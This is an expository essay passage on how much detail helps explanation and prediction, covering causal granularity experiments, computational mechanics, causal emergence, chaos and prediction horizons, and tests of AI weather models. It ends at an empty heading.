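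### How people make the trade

Kinney and Lombrozo (2024), in *Building compressed causal models of the world*, tested how people make such decisions. They measured information in bits, where one bit is what you learn from the result of a fair coin toss. A cause carries information about an effect to the extent that learning how someone has set the cause reduces uncertainty about the effect, averaged over the possible settings. The cost of a coarser description is then

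information lost = information from the fine cause − information from the coarse cause.

In the first experiment, 450 adults in the United States read about an invented insect, mushroom or rock. In the insect version, 70% of larvae from a warm, dry tank developed blue wings, compared with 1% from a cold tank. The figure for a warm, humid tank was 70%, 85% or 98%, depending on the participant's group. Participants then rated, from −3 to 3, how good it would be to include various statements in a summary. Two of these were that a warm tank causes blue wings and that a warm, humid tank does.

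At 70%, humidity makes no difference, so the coarse statement, which leaves it out, loses no information. People in that group rated the coarse statement higher on average. At 85% the coarse statement loses 0.01 bits, and the ratings did not differ significantly. At 98% it loses 0.06 bits, and people rated the detailed statement higher. Across the three groups, the share of people who strictly preferred the coarse statement fell from 36% to 21% to 10%. In a second experiment with 483 people, the losses were 0, 0.04 and 0.11 bits, and the share fell from 39% to 10% to 2%.

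These ratings might instead reflect how much each stated cause raises the chance of the effect. Kinney and Lombrozo checked this in a third experiment, with 458 people, by constructing two data sets that differed on that measure. The coarse statement lost no information in either set, and people's preference for it was about the same in both.

The results suggest that people value both brevity and information and will give up a little of one for the other. But in the first experiment, the statistical analysis explained only about 8% of the variation in how much people preferred one statement to the other. The instructions also asked them to imagine summarising a report briefly, which may have favoured the shorter statement. Kinney and Lombrozo mention a 2017 study by Bechlivanidis and colleagues in which people preferred concrete detail in explanations of single events, even when the detail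 didn't help predict them. Kinney and Lombrozo reply that explaining one event is a different task from describing a general pattern. If so, their experiments are only indirect evidence about Sophie's peck or Putnam's peg. The preference for brevity may also come from limited memory, which a more powerful mind would not have.

### What a detail is worth

In *Getting the details just right*, Kinney (2018) proposes that the right amount of detail depends on what the information is worth to a particular person. In Kinney's example, Smith sells life insurance and is considering an application from Jones. If she refuses all smokers, she would pay to learn whether Jones smokes but not how many cigarettes he has smoked. For her, the better explanation of his later cancer is that he was a smoker. If she would insure some light smokers, the number could change her decision, so the better explanation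 includes it.

The price comes from a standard formula in decision theory. Let *o* be something the agent might observe, *a* an action open to her, and *u* the benefit she gets. The value of the observation is

Σ *p*(*o*) · max E(*u* | *a*, *o*) − max E(*u* | *a*),

where the sum runs over everything she might observe and each maximum is over her possible actions. The first term is the benefit she can expect if she observes first and then picks the best action, and the second is what she can expect if she has to choose without looking. Information that never changes her choice is worth nothing.

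In his dissertation, *The problem of granularity for scientific explanation* (2019), Kinney argues that there is "rarely a unique level of granularity" at which a cause explains a phenomenon, and that an explanation's depth depends on the particular agent and the decision they face. He thinks it isn't worth looking for a reason to prefer coarse explanations that holds regardless of anyone's interests, which Franklin-Hall had called a kind of Holy Grail.

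His later experiments with Lombrozo put people in the position of making a decision, such as which headache medicines to stock in a pharmacy. One drug, Reptol, came in two types, one helping 70% of patients and the other more than 80%. The type matters to someone who requires a drug to help 80% of patients, but not to someone who requires it to help only half. Kinney and Lombrozo report that people's judgements were affected by whether the lost information mattered for the decision, as their theory predicts.

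### Four strains and a new drug

An agent's abilities can change the value of detail. In a simple example, a disease has four equally common strains, and a doctor has two treatments, A and B. The table gives each treatment's chance of curing each strain, including a treatment C that nobody has invented yet.

| Treatment | Strain 1 | Strain 2 | Strain 3 | Strain 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
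| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A doctor who knows nothing about a patient's strain should give A, which cures (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2)/4 = 0.50 of patients. Suppose a cheap test shows whether the strain is "1 or 2" or "3 or 4". She then gives A to the first group and B to the second, which cures (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.6)/4 = 0.75 of patients, a gain of 0.25. An expensive test that identifies the exact strain wouldn't raise the cure rate further, because she would still give A for strains 1 and 2 and B for strains 3 and 4.

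Now suppose somebody invents treatment C. With the cheap test, C is no use, because it would cure only half of the patients with strain 1 or 2, and A already cures 0.8 of them. With the exact test, the doctor can give C to the patients with strain 1 and cure (1 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.6)/4 = 0.775 of all patients. The extra detail now raises the cure rate by 0.025, or one more cure for every 40 patients. It does so because the doctor has a new option, though the disease and her aim are the same.

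More power does not always favour more detail, though. If one drug cured every strain, the doctor would cure everyone without a test, and even the coarse information would be useless to her. In *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, Kinney and Watson (2020) similarly argue that an algorithm that groups causes without regard to an agent's interests sometimes keeps distinctions she has reason to ignore and sometimes loses others that matter to her.

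### Deeper understanding or more uses

Having C does not by itself give the doctor a deeper understanding of the disease. When a patient with strain 1 takes A and recovers, part of the explanation is that A cures strain 1 nine times in ten and strain 2 only seven times in ten. This was true before anyone invented C, and a doctor who knew it then understood the recovery just as well. C made the distinction between the strains useful, but no more relevant to why A worked.

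Once the universal cure existed, no doctor would need to learn a patient's strain. Yet the strains would still explain why some earlier patients had recovered on A while others had not, and it would be odd if that explanation became shallower because a chemist made a better drug. Kinney's measure seems to me a good way to judge which details are worth having for a decision, but a poor way to judge how well someone understands. He might not entirely object, since he agrees in a comment below his essay on detail that scientists sometimes pursue finer explanations simply to learn more about the world. He says he only wanted to explain why people sometimes prefer coarse ones.

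New abilities can still deepen understanding indirectly. A chemist who saw that C cures strain 1 but never strain 2 would want to know why, and might find a difference between the strains that also explained why A works better on strain 1. C would then have served as an experiment that revealed an existing difference, which a clever enough mind might have discovered without the drug.

Kinney's framework also covers someone who only wants to know what will happen. Kinney and Lombrozo consider an agent who aims only to assign accurate probabilities to an effect, and who scores more for expecting something that seemed unlikely beforehand. They prove that for this agent, the value of the information lost in a coarser description equals the full amount of information lost. Suppose the doctor gives everyone A and wants to predict who will recover. Knowing the exact strain gives her about 0.30 bits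 about each result, and knowing only the pair of strains gives her about 0.28. The exact test is therefore useful to her as a forecaster even without C.

A forecaster with limited time might still settle for the quicker test, and a faster forecaster would have less reason to. But neither would gain from a test that divided strain 1 into two varieties if both responded to A the same way. An agent with this aim, however intelligent, gains nothing from more detail once further distinctions stop changing the odds.

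## When a coarse description already holds everything that helps prediction

Computational mechanics, a theory of how systems store and process information, gives an exact way to find where more detail stops improving predictions. Unlike the arguments about Putnam's peg, this method doesn't depend on judging which explanation is better. James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced the basic ideas in 1989, and *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) traces them to methods for detecting chaos in turbulent fluids.

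### Grouping pasts that predict the same future

Suppose a device prints a 0 or a 1 every second, and someone who can't see inside it wants to forecast what it will print. She has only the record of its past outputs. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, show how to get the most out of such a record with the least memory:

1. Take every past that the device could have produced.
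2. For each past, work out the probability of every possible continuation, of any length.
3. Put two pasts in the same group if all these probabilities match.

They call the groups causal states. In symbols, two pasts *x* and *x*′ belong to the same causal state if

*P*(future | *x*) = *P*(future | *x*′) for every possible future.

If the device prints the results of coin tosses, every past gives the same odds for the next result, so there is only one causal state and the forecaster has nothing to remember. If it alternates between 0 and 1, there are two causal states, one for pasts that end in 0 and one for pasts that end in 1, so she has to remember one bit.

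The current causal state and the next output together determine the next causal state. So the forecaster can throw away the record and keep only the current state, which she updates after each output.

### Why no other summary of the past does better

A function of the past is any rule that turns a record into a summary, such as "the last three outputs" or "the share of 1s so far". Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that no other function of the past predicts better than the causal states, and that any that predicts equally well needs at least as much memory.

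The proof compares how much uncertainty each summary leaves. If the next output is 1 with probability *p*, the uncertainty in bits is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain result. A summary can lose information that was in the record but can't add any, so on average it never leaves less uncertainty than the whole record does. The causal states lose nothing that matters, because every past in a group gives the same odds. They therefore predict as well as the whole record, and nothing computed from the record can predict better.

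A summary smaller than the causal states would predict worse, because any summary that predicts as well must keep them all apart. For example, a summary might group together pasts from two causal states, one where the next output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and one where it is certain to be 1. A forecaster who can't tell these states apart has to use odds somewhere in between. Mixing different odds always leaves more uncertainty, on average, than keeping them separate, so the forecasts get worse. Splitting the causal states further takes more memory and doesn't improve any forecast.

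The smallest sufficient summary can still be enormous. Suppose the device prints opening and closing brackets that always match up in the end. The odds of a closing bracket depend on whether any brackets are open, so the forecaster has to keep count of them, and that count can grow without limit. Shalizi and Crutchfield allow for infinitely many causal states. In such cases, a mind with more memory can keep improving its forecasts slightly, approaching the best possible accuracy but never reaching it with finite memory.

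### The golden mean process

A standard example is the golden mean process, in which the device has two states, A and B. In A it prints 1 and stays in A, or prints 0 and goes to B, each with probability 1/2. In B it always prints 1 and returns to A. The output is random but never contains two 0s in a row, as in 1101011101. The number of allowed sequences is 2 for length one, 3 for length two, 5 for length three and 8 for length four. *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (2009) explains that the ratio between successive counts approaches the golden ratio, about 1.618, which gives the process its name.

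A and B are the causal states. The device is in B after it outputs a 0 and in A after it outputs a 1, so the last output determines which state it is in. Let *a* be the share of time it spends in A. It reaches B only from A, and half of its steps from A lead there, so 1 − *a* = *a*/2 and *a* = 2/3.

The entropy rate is the uncertainty about the next output that remains when the whole past is known. *Information-related complexity* (2013) describes it as the uncertainty per symbol that finding the system's structure cannot remove. In A the next output is as uncertain as a fair coin toss, and in B it is certain, so the entropy rate is

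(2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 0 = 2/3 bit.

The forecaster has to store an average of *H*(2/3) ≈ 0.918 bits to specify the current state. *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) gives the same values for both quantities.

The best possible guesser is right half the time in A and always right in B, which gives an overall score of (2/3)(1/2) + (1/3)(1) = 2/3. A superintelligence with the same record could not beat that score, and a child who always guessed 1 would match it, since two-thirds of the outputs are 1s. Knowing the states improves only the probabilities a guesser can assign to each output, not the share of correct guesses. If a bookmaker offered even odds on every output, someone who knew the states could bet everything on 1 after each 0 and never lose. She would double her money every three outputs, on average. Someone who knew only that 1s are twice as common as 0s could never safely bet everything.

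Keeping more of the record wouldn't help her. Suppose she tracks the last two outputs, which can be 11, 01 or 10. These pairs are equally common, so she now stores log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. But the odds for the next output are the same after 11 as after 01, so her forecasts don't change. *Inferring Pattern and Disorder in Close-Packed Structures from X-ray Diffraction Studies*, which uses the process to describe disorder in crystals, includes a larger model of this kind and notes that it is not minimal.

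A stronger mind could discover the pattern sooner, but the data limit how soon. The golden mean process gives 1 two-thirds of the time, as would a suitably biased coin. Someone who knows only this frequency has 0.918 bits of uncertainty about each output of the process, while someone who knows its states has 0.667. The difference, about 0.25 bits, is also the average evidence that each output provides against the biased coin. Evidence of 100 to 1 takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, so even a very intelligent observer needs about 26 outputs to reach it.

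The limit here is on prediction. Two devices could print this process for different reasons, one because a spring has to reset after every 0 and the other because a programmer ruled out consecutive 0s, and still have the same causal states. Shalizi and Crutchfield use "cause" in what they call an extremely weak sense, taken from David Hume, in which one kind of event causes another if the second regularly follows the first. A forecaster who predicts the spring device as well as the record allows may still not know whether oiling the spring would let it print two 0s in a row. Opening the device could therefore improve her understanding even if it did not improve her forecasts.

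### Coarse levels that predict themselves

The causal states summarise a past at a single level of detail. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) examines whether someone forecasting a coarse quantity, such as the temperature of a gas, would do better with access to the fine state. The paper uses a comparison to software. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b but not on the spins of the electrons in the computer's transistors.

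Let *X* be the fine process and *Z* a coarse description of it. *Z* is informationally closed if

*I*(past of *Z*; future of *Z*) = *I*(past of *X*; future of *Z*),

where *I* is the number of bits that one thing gives about another. Someone who knows the past of *Z* can then forecast *Z* as well as someone who knows every detail of *X*.

One example is the Ehrenfest model of a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, one molecule is picked at random and moves to the other chamber with probability *q*. Suppose there are 40 molecules, 30 of them on the left, and *q* is 1/2. The number on the left falls to 29 with probability (1/2)(30/40) = 0.375, rises to 31 with probability 0.125, and otherwise stays the same. More than 800 million arrangements put 30 molecules on the left, and all of them give these same probabilities. A fine description that tracks every molecule distinguishes about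 a trillion states, while a coarse one that records only the number on the left distinguishes 41, but the extra detail doesn't help predict that number.

Knowing which molecule is where would therefore not improve a mind's predictions, but this depends on the model choosing at random which molecule crosses next. In a real gas, the molecules' positions and velocities determine which one crosses next, so Laplace's demon could forecast every crossing. The result therefore doesn't show that all finer information about a real gas is irrelevant to prediction.

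Rosas and colleagues also define causal closure. A level is causally closed when someone can make every change that matters to its future by acting at that level, without checking the finer details. They prove that this is equivalent to informational closure. So if past numbers of molecules predict later numbers as well as the full fine-grained past does, setting the number of molecules gives all the control over later numbers that anyone could have. This holds only if the fine description covers the whole system. Otherwise, the states are only a best guess at the causes, as with the device that might or might not contain a spring.

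Computational closure is a weaker property, which a coarse level has when grouping the causal states of the fine process yields the causal states of the coarse one. A simplified version of the fine model is then the right model for the coarse level. For coarse descriptions of the system's present state, informational closure guarantees computational closure, but not the reverse. Suppose a machine tosses a coin every minute and displays each result a minute late. The displayed sequence has no pattern, so it needs only one causal state. Grouping all the machine's causal states together gives that one state, so the display is computationally closed. But it is not informationally closed, because anyone who looks inside the machine knows what it will display next.

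A system can have more than one closed level, and the level at which more detail stops helping depends on what someone wants to forecast. In another of their examples, a walker moves at random around a network of tightly connected communities, two with 10 nodes and three with 20. Knowing which community the walker is in now is enough to forecast which one it will visit next, and knowing only the current community's size is enough to forecast the size of the next.

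Closure alone does not make a level interesting. A description that puts every state into one group predicts itself perfectly, because at that level nothing ever changes. Rosas and colleagues deal with this by checking whether a level has more than one causal state. The review *Emergence* (2025) questions how the different kinds of closure relate to novelty, which is one way of defining emergence. But a level doesn't have to be novel to limit how well its future can be predicted.

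A coarse description can save a lot of computation. Some simulations of refugee movements follow every person, so they take more computation as the number of people grows. Under certain conditions, the current number of people at each location is all that helps predict later numbers, so a program can simulate the numbers directly and still get exact probabilities. A superintelligence with unlimited computing power could follow every person, but it would forecast the numbers no better than this program. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are difficult to apply to data from large real systems, so it is not clear how many coarse levels in nature are closed.

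### Whether grouping can add information

Informational closure means that a coarse description loses nothing that helps prediction. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel goes further and claims that a coarse description can contain more information about causes than the fine one. He calls this causal emergence. His measure, effective information, is based on an imagined experiment in which someone sets a system to each of its states equally often. It is the average number of bits that the chosen state gives about the next one.

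In an example from Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, a system has eight states. From any of the first seven, it moves to one of those seven at random, with probability 1/7 each. The eighth state always leads to itself. Over the whole experiment, the eight possible next states are equally common, which makes log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty. Knowing that the system started in one of the seven still leaves log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits, and knowing that it started in the eighth leaves none. The effective information is

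3 − (7/8) × 2.81 ≈ 0.54 bits.

Grouping the seven states into one leaves the system with two coarse states, each of which always leads to itself. Setting each of them half the time gives 1 bit, almost twice as much.

Computational mechanics would also merge the seven states, since they all give the same odds for the future. The disagreement is over whether merging them adds anything. An obvious objection to Hoel is that he ran two different experiments, starting in the eighth state an eighth of the time for the fine description and half the time for the coarse one. The table shows the results when both descriptions start in the eighth state equally often and the other seven states split the remaining trials evenly.

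| Share of trials starting in the eighth state | Fine description | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The whole gain comes from changing the experiment. This is true in general, because grouping can't add information when the starting states stay the same.

Hoel accepts that grouping "warps" the distribution of interventions and compares this to coding a message. A noisy telephone line has a capacity, the most information anyone can send through it by choosing the inputs well, and a good code gets closer to it. He argues that a coarse description is like a good code for a system's causes. The comparison is apt, but someone with the fine description can use the code too. She could send one bit per step through the eight-state system by starting it in either the first state or the eighth. Whether she notices that this works depends on her cognitive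 power.

*Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (Comolatti and Hoel, 2022) discusses a related objection from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that average effective information is no higher at the coarse level if the starting states occur as often as they do when the system runs by itself. Comolatti and Hoel reply that some individual transitions still show a gain, and that many other measures of causation show one too. That is a fair defence of the broader idea of causal emergence, but it doesn't give the coarse forecaster an advantage, because her average success depends on all the transitions.

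The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports other criticisms, including that the equal distribution has no empirical basis and that some groupings are ambiguous. Another of Hoel's examples shows the ambiguity. Seven states still never lead to the eighth, but they no longer behave alike. From the first, the system can reach only five of the seven. Effective information is 0.81 bits at the fine level and 1 bit after grouping, so the grouping scores higher on Hoel's measure. But if the eight starting states are kept equally likely, the grouped description gives only 0.54 bits. It has lost about a quarter of a bit about where the system goes next, and "put the system in the group" no longer specifies a single set of odds. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) notes that later work also requires the coarse states to predict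 the fine ones to a set accuracy.

Causal emergence would not occur in a world where every fine state led to exactly one next state and no two led to the same one, because effective information would already be at its maximum. Newton's mechanics has this property, so Laplace's demon would find no grouping of states with more effective information than its own description. Hoel treats it as an open question whether real physics is like this, and points out that scientists often have to work with fine levels that are noisy or unknown.

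In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) acknowledges the criticism of the equal distribution and replaces effective information with two basic quantities. The sufficiency of a cause is the probability of the effect given the cause. Its necessity is one minus the probability of the effect when another of the system's states takes the cause's place. He adds the two, subtracts 1 and tracks how the result changes as he merges states step by step. The revised theory allows several levels of a system, such as a computer's circuits, machine code and operating system, to contribute to its causal workings, whereas the earlier theory picked out only one.

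He still gives the states at each level equal weight, but maintains that emergence no longer depends on this choice. He seems to be right in the eight-state example. One version of the new score divides the effective information by the logarithm of the number of states. If half the trials start in the eighth state, both descriptions carry 1 bit, but the fine one scores 1/3 and the coarse one scores 1. The coarse description still scores higher because it carries the same information with fewer states.

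Such a score is more like proportionality than a measure of forecasting, and Hoel stresses that prediction and causation are different. For example, he attributes a thermostat's reading to the temperature of the room rather than the exact state of every particle in it, much as Putnam attributed whether the peg fits to its shape.

### New observations

The limit on how accurately the golden mean process can be predicted applies only to someone who relies on the record of its outputs. Shalizi and Crutchfield state this assumption, and they also assume that the forecaster knows the exact probabilities and that these don't change over time. If a hidden wheel inside the device determines each output, someone who can see the wheel may be right every time. Looking inside the machine that displays its coin tosses late also raises the best possible score, from one half to 1.

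Real forecasts improve in the same way. A table based only on past high waters at Liverpool can't account for a storm, but a barometer can help, because the sea rises by about a centimetre for each millibar that the air pressure falls. The combined record of water and air has its own causal states and entropy rate, and so a new ceiling on prediction. More precise water heights, say to a tenth of a millimetre, might not raise the ceiling at all.

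Shalizi and Crutchfield see an advantage in excluding outside information when the aim is to understand the pattern in a process. Someone with a second copy of a document can predict the first almost perfectly, whether it is a carefully argued scientific paper or gibberish typed by a monkey, but learns nothing from doing so about how the text is organised.

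## How far better measurement extends prediction of chaotic systems

A barometer improves a tide forecast because it supplies a new kind of information. Measuring the same quantities more precisely can also help, but it helps little in a chaotic system. A system is chaotic if small differences between two starting states grow exponentially, until the two have no more in common than states picked at random. Even if such a system follows an exact rule with no element of chance, forecasts of it fail because nobody knows the starting state exactly.

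Even simple arithmetic can be chaotic, such as repeatedly replacing a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*). If *x* = sin²*θ*, the next number is 4 sin²*θ* cos²*θ*, which equals sin²(2*θ*), so each step doubles the angle *θ* and any error in it. Someone who knows the starting angle to within a millionth of a radian could be off by about one radian, or 60 degrees, after 20 steps, and would then know almost nothing about *x*.

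### The horizon when errors grow exponentially

The prediction horizon is the time after which a forecast is no better than the system's long-run average. Let *δ* be the error in the starting measurement, and suppose that errors grow at a constant rate *λ*, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent. After a time *t* the error is *δe*^(*λt*). If Δ is the error at which the forecast becomes useless, the horizon *T* is the time at which *δe*^(*λT*) = Δ, so

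*T* = (1/*λ*) ln(Δ/*δ*).

If errors double every two days, *λ* is about 0.35 per day. Measuring a million times more accurately makes *δ* a million times smaller. Since a million is about 2²⁰, the error then needs 20 more doublings to reach Δ, which extends the forecast by 40 days. Another 40 days would require another millionfold improvement, and extending the original forecast by a year would require measurements about 10⁵⁵ times more accurate than the original ones.

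Cognitive power does not appear in the formula. A more intelligent forecaster might reduce *δ* by designing better instruments or by working out the starting state more accurately from the same readings, but the horizon grows only with the logarithm of the improvement. The horizon has no upper limit, and it would be infinite for Laplace's demon, whose *δ* is zero.

### Lorenz's finite horizon

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that two nearly identical states of a flow with motion at many scales become as different as randomly chosen ones within a time that "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". *Beyond chaos* (2025), a review of turbulence research, quotes this proposal.

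The reason is that smaller eddies change faster. An eddy lasts for roughly its size divided by the speed at which it swirls. In the standard theory of turbulence, that speed is proportional to the cube root of the size, so an eddy half as large swirls about 0.79 times as fast and lasts 0.5/0.79 ≈ 0.63 times as long. Suppose a forecaster has measured only the largest eddies, and the errors from smaller ones take a time *τ* to spoil her forecast. If she also measures eddies half as large, the errors have to start one level further down, which delays them by another 0.63*τ*. Even if she measures every scale, the total delay is only

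*τ*(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = *τ*/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7*τ*.

If *τ* were five days, the longest possible prediction horizon would be about 13.5 days. Measuring every eddy from 1,000 kilometres across down to one kilometre would provide 13.4 of those days, and measuring everything smaller would add about two hours.

*Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) expresses the same idea as a growth rate. An error of size *δ* in the speed of the flow grows at a rate of about *ε*/*δ*², where *ε* is the rate at which energy passes from large eddies to small ones. In ordinary chaos the rate is the same for all small errors, whereas here it rises without limit as the error shrinks. Multiplying the rate by *δ* gives d*δ*/d*t* = *ε*/*δ*, which means that *δ*² increases steadily by 2*ε* per unit of time. The horizon is then

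*T* = (Δ² − *δ*²)/(2*ε*),

which is finite even when *δ* is zero. The table compares what better measurement achieves in the two cases.

| Starting error as a share of Δ | Horizon in ordinary chaos | Horizon in a flow with many scales |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 doubling time | 75% of the maximum |
| 1/10 | 3.3 doubling times | 99% of the maximum |
| 1/1,000 | 10 doubling times | 99.9999% of the maximum |
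| 1/1,000,000 | 20 doubling times | practically the maximum |

Real fluids have a smallest eddy size, because friction within the fluid smooths out anything finer. Below that scale, errors grow as they do in ordinary chaos, so better measurement could in principle extend the prediction horizon again, but the gain would be too small to be useful in practice. If errors at that scale doubled every second, predicting one more day ahead would require measurements 10²⁶⁰⁰⁰ times more precise.

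### Spontaneous stochasticity

Physicists now connect Lorenz's claim with an effect called spontaneous stochasticity. *Spontaneous stochasticity in the fluctuating Navier-Stokes equations on a logarithmic lattice* (2025) describes how, in some systems, a fluid's flow stays random even as its friction and any random disturbances shrink to nothing, although its equations then contain no randomness.

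*Onsager's "Ideal Turbulence" Theory* (2024) traces this to the equations for a fluid without friction, which can have many solutions from the same starting state. In 2014, Tim Palmer and colleagues had instead proposed that the equations with friction lack a unique solution. If real fluids always have some friction, and the equations with friction have one solution for each starting state, then a perfect mind that knew that state exactly could still predict the fluid's future.

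According to *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (2024), the random motion of molecules, which no instrument can remove, is enough by itself to change the largest eddies within a few of their turnover times. A forecaster who had measured every eddy perfectly would still fail to predict them beyond that time unless she also knew how the molecules were moving.

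So far, support for the effect comes from theory and simplified models. The 2025 work on logarithmic lattices notes that nobody had tested it, even by computer, in the full three-dimensional equations of fluid motion. The effect may also be hard to recognise in nature. *From the butterfly effect to intrinsic randomness* (2020) warns that an observer could easily confuse it with ordinary chaos that starts from a small but finite disturbance.

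### Tests with weather models

The atmosphere is the most important practical case, and researchers have tested it by starting several forecasts from almost identical states. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, compared two kinds of model. ICON, a conventional model, solves the equations of physics. Pangu-Weather is a neural network that learned from 39 years of reconstructed past weather. Selz and Craig took the errors in today's estimates of the starting state, shrank them a thousandfold and ran five forecasts for three days. The differences exploded within hours in ICON but only about tripled over the three days in Pangu-Weather, where they ended up five orders of magnitude smaller. (Both figures refer to the variance of the wind.)

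The two researchers repeated the test with six AI models in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026). They reduced the starting errors from 100% of today's level to 0.1% and recorded how long the forecasts took to drift apart by a set amount. In ICON, that time increased at a steady rate until the errors reached about 10% of today's level, then increased more slowly and levelled off at 12 to 13 days. In Pangu-Weather and another network, Aurora, it kept increasing at the same rate down to 0.1%, as if weather were ordinary chaos with no final limit on prediction.

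Some of the other networks did show a limit, such as 15 days for Google DeepMind's GraphCast. But the rapid early growth of errors came from numerical noise in the computation and was unrelated to rain or storms, where it begins in ICON. In two of the models, this growth disappeared when Selz and Craig used an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip.

The change at 10% occurs because the 0.63 factor fits only atmospheric motions smaller than about 400 kilometres. At larger scales, the observed distribution of energy implies that eddies of different sizes last about equally long, so errors grow as in ordinary chaos. Today's errors are still mostly of this kind, so forecasts can still improve somewhat before Lorenz's limit applies.

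### Thirty-day forecasts made with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week limit. They ran GraphCast from a past date, compared the forecast with the weather that followed, and calculated how to change the starting state to reduce the error. They repeated this many times for each of 732 starting times in 2020. The adjustments reduced the ten-day error by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they adjusted the starting state to reduce the error over 32 days, and those forecasts remained useful by a common standard for 27.5 days.

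Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting state required knowing the weather that followed. Vonich and Hakim present the result as proof that such starting states exist. They argue that because GraphCast followed the real atmosphere for so long, large-scale weather must be predictable at least that far ahead, and that small errors may affect it only weakly.

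Another explanation is that GraphCast is so sensitive to small changes that someone who knows the outcome can steer it along the right path, even if the real weather took that path because of a disturbance too small to appear in the model. Errors in GraphCast double about once a day, so a change of one part in a million can transform its weather 20 days later. Consistent with this, Vonich and Hakim needed extra numerical precision for the longest runs because the adjustments had to become increasingly fine. The adjusted states also helped Pangu-Weather much less, reducing its error at four days by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

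Vonich and Hakim's follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), further weakens their original conclusion. They adjusted GraphCast's network instead of the starting state, which reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting state. So when a corrected starting state fits past weather well, the correction may have fixed errors in that state or made up for faults in the model. They then accepted changes to the starting state only when these also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The gain from the new starting states fell to 31% in GraphCast but rose from 14% to 21% in Pangu-Weather. Vonich and Hakim now say that possible overfitting makes their 30-day result less certain as evidence of a longer limit.

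The two teams' results neither refute nor prove the two-week limit. GraphCast lacks a realistic version of the process thought to impose the limit, so its success cannot show that the process is weak in the real atmosphere. But ICON is also only a model. The evidence for a finite limit is stronger than the evidence for any particular number of days. Vonich and Hakim point out that the two-week figure originally came from a 1966 report on an early model whose errors doubled every five days, and that some detailed modern simulations give 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

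### Why less detail can give better forecasts

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for both the skill of AI weather models and their failure to reproduce rapid error growth. The training data leave out small, fast motions. The models learn the average effect of those motions on large-scale weather without simulating them, and so avoid the errors that the motions would spread.

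One test used a simple chaotic system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted those variables about seven times more accurately than networks trained on the full data. The official versions of Pangu-Weather show a similar pattern. The version that advances a day at a time stays skilful for 9.3 days, while errors grow much faster in the version that advances an hour at a time, which loses its skill after 2.0 days.

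Fine detail wouldn't harm a perfect forecaster, which could ignore any information that didn't help, as with causal states. The networks do worse because they make small mistakes about the fast motions, and those mistakes grow. A better mind might make fewer mistakes, but it would still start from imperfect measurements.

In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) examined four newer AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts. In all four, errors spread from small scales to large ones, as they should, but the models reproduced the fast initial growth poorly. The clearest failure was in NeuralGCM, where differences at a scale of about 400 kilometres began more than ten times too small and remained too small. Chen and colleagues started every forecast on 26 June 2021, the same stormy day that Selz and Craig used, so repeating both tests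 on other dates would be useful.

### Pinball and the limits of any mind

Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos sets a low limit on some abilities of any mind that obeys the laws of physics. They list sources of error, including the finite precision of instruments, rounding in calculations, outside forces and the motion of atoms. A superintelligence could reduce some of these but not all, and chaos would eventually amplify the remaining errors enough to ruin a forecast.

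Pinball shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a ball bounces among round posts, with its centre 2.5 centimetres from a post's centre when they touch, and travels 5 centimetres between bounces. If its path is off to one side by *δ*, it strikes the post where the surface faces a slightly different way, and it rebounds at an angle that is wrong by about 2*δ*/2.5. By the next post, its sideways error is roughly

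*δ* + 5 × (2*δ*/2.5) = 5*δ*.

An error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, therefore grows to 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 centimetres, after 12 bounces. The ball could then miss the next post. Someone who measured its position to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict about three bounces, so measuring it a million times more precisely adds only about nine more. Measuring it to within a thousandth of an atom's width would add another four.

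The calculation seems right, but it covers only the exact path of the ball. Heninger and Johnson also note that the statistics of simple chaotic systems often remain predictable. In the rule 4*x*(1 − *x*), the angle is spread evenly over the long run for almost every starting value. The value of *x* is below 1/4 when the angle is within 30 degrees of 0 or 180. That range covers 60 of the 180 degrees, so *x* is below 1/4 a third of the time. Anyone can know this without being able to predict *x* 20 steps ahead. Similarly, a pinball expert could simulate millions of games and work out how often the ball ends up in each hole.

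Heninger and Johnson add that some chaotic systems do not allow even statistical prediction, because their statistics may change unpredictably or depend on how the system started. A superintelligence might find patterns in such systems that people have missed, but it could not recover the detail that chaos has made unpredictable.

### Steering instead of predicting

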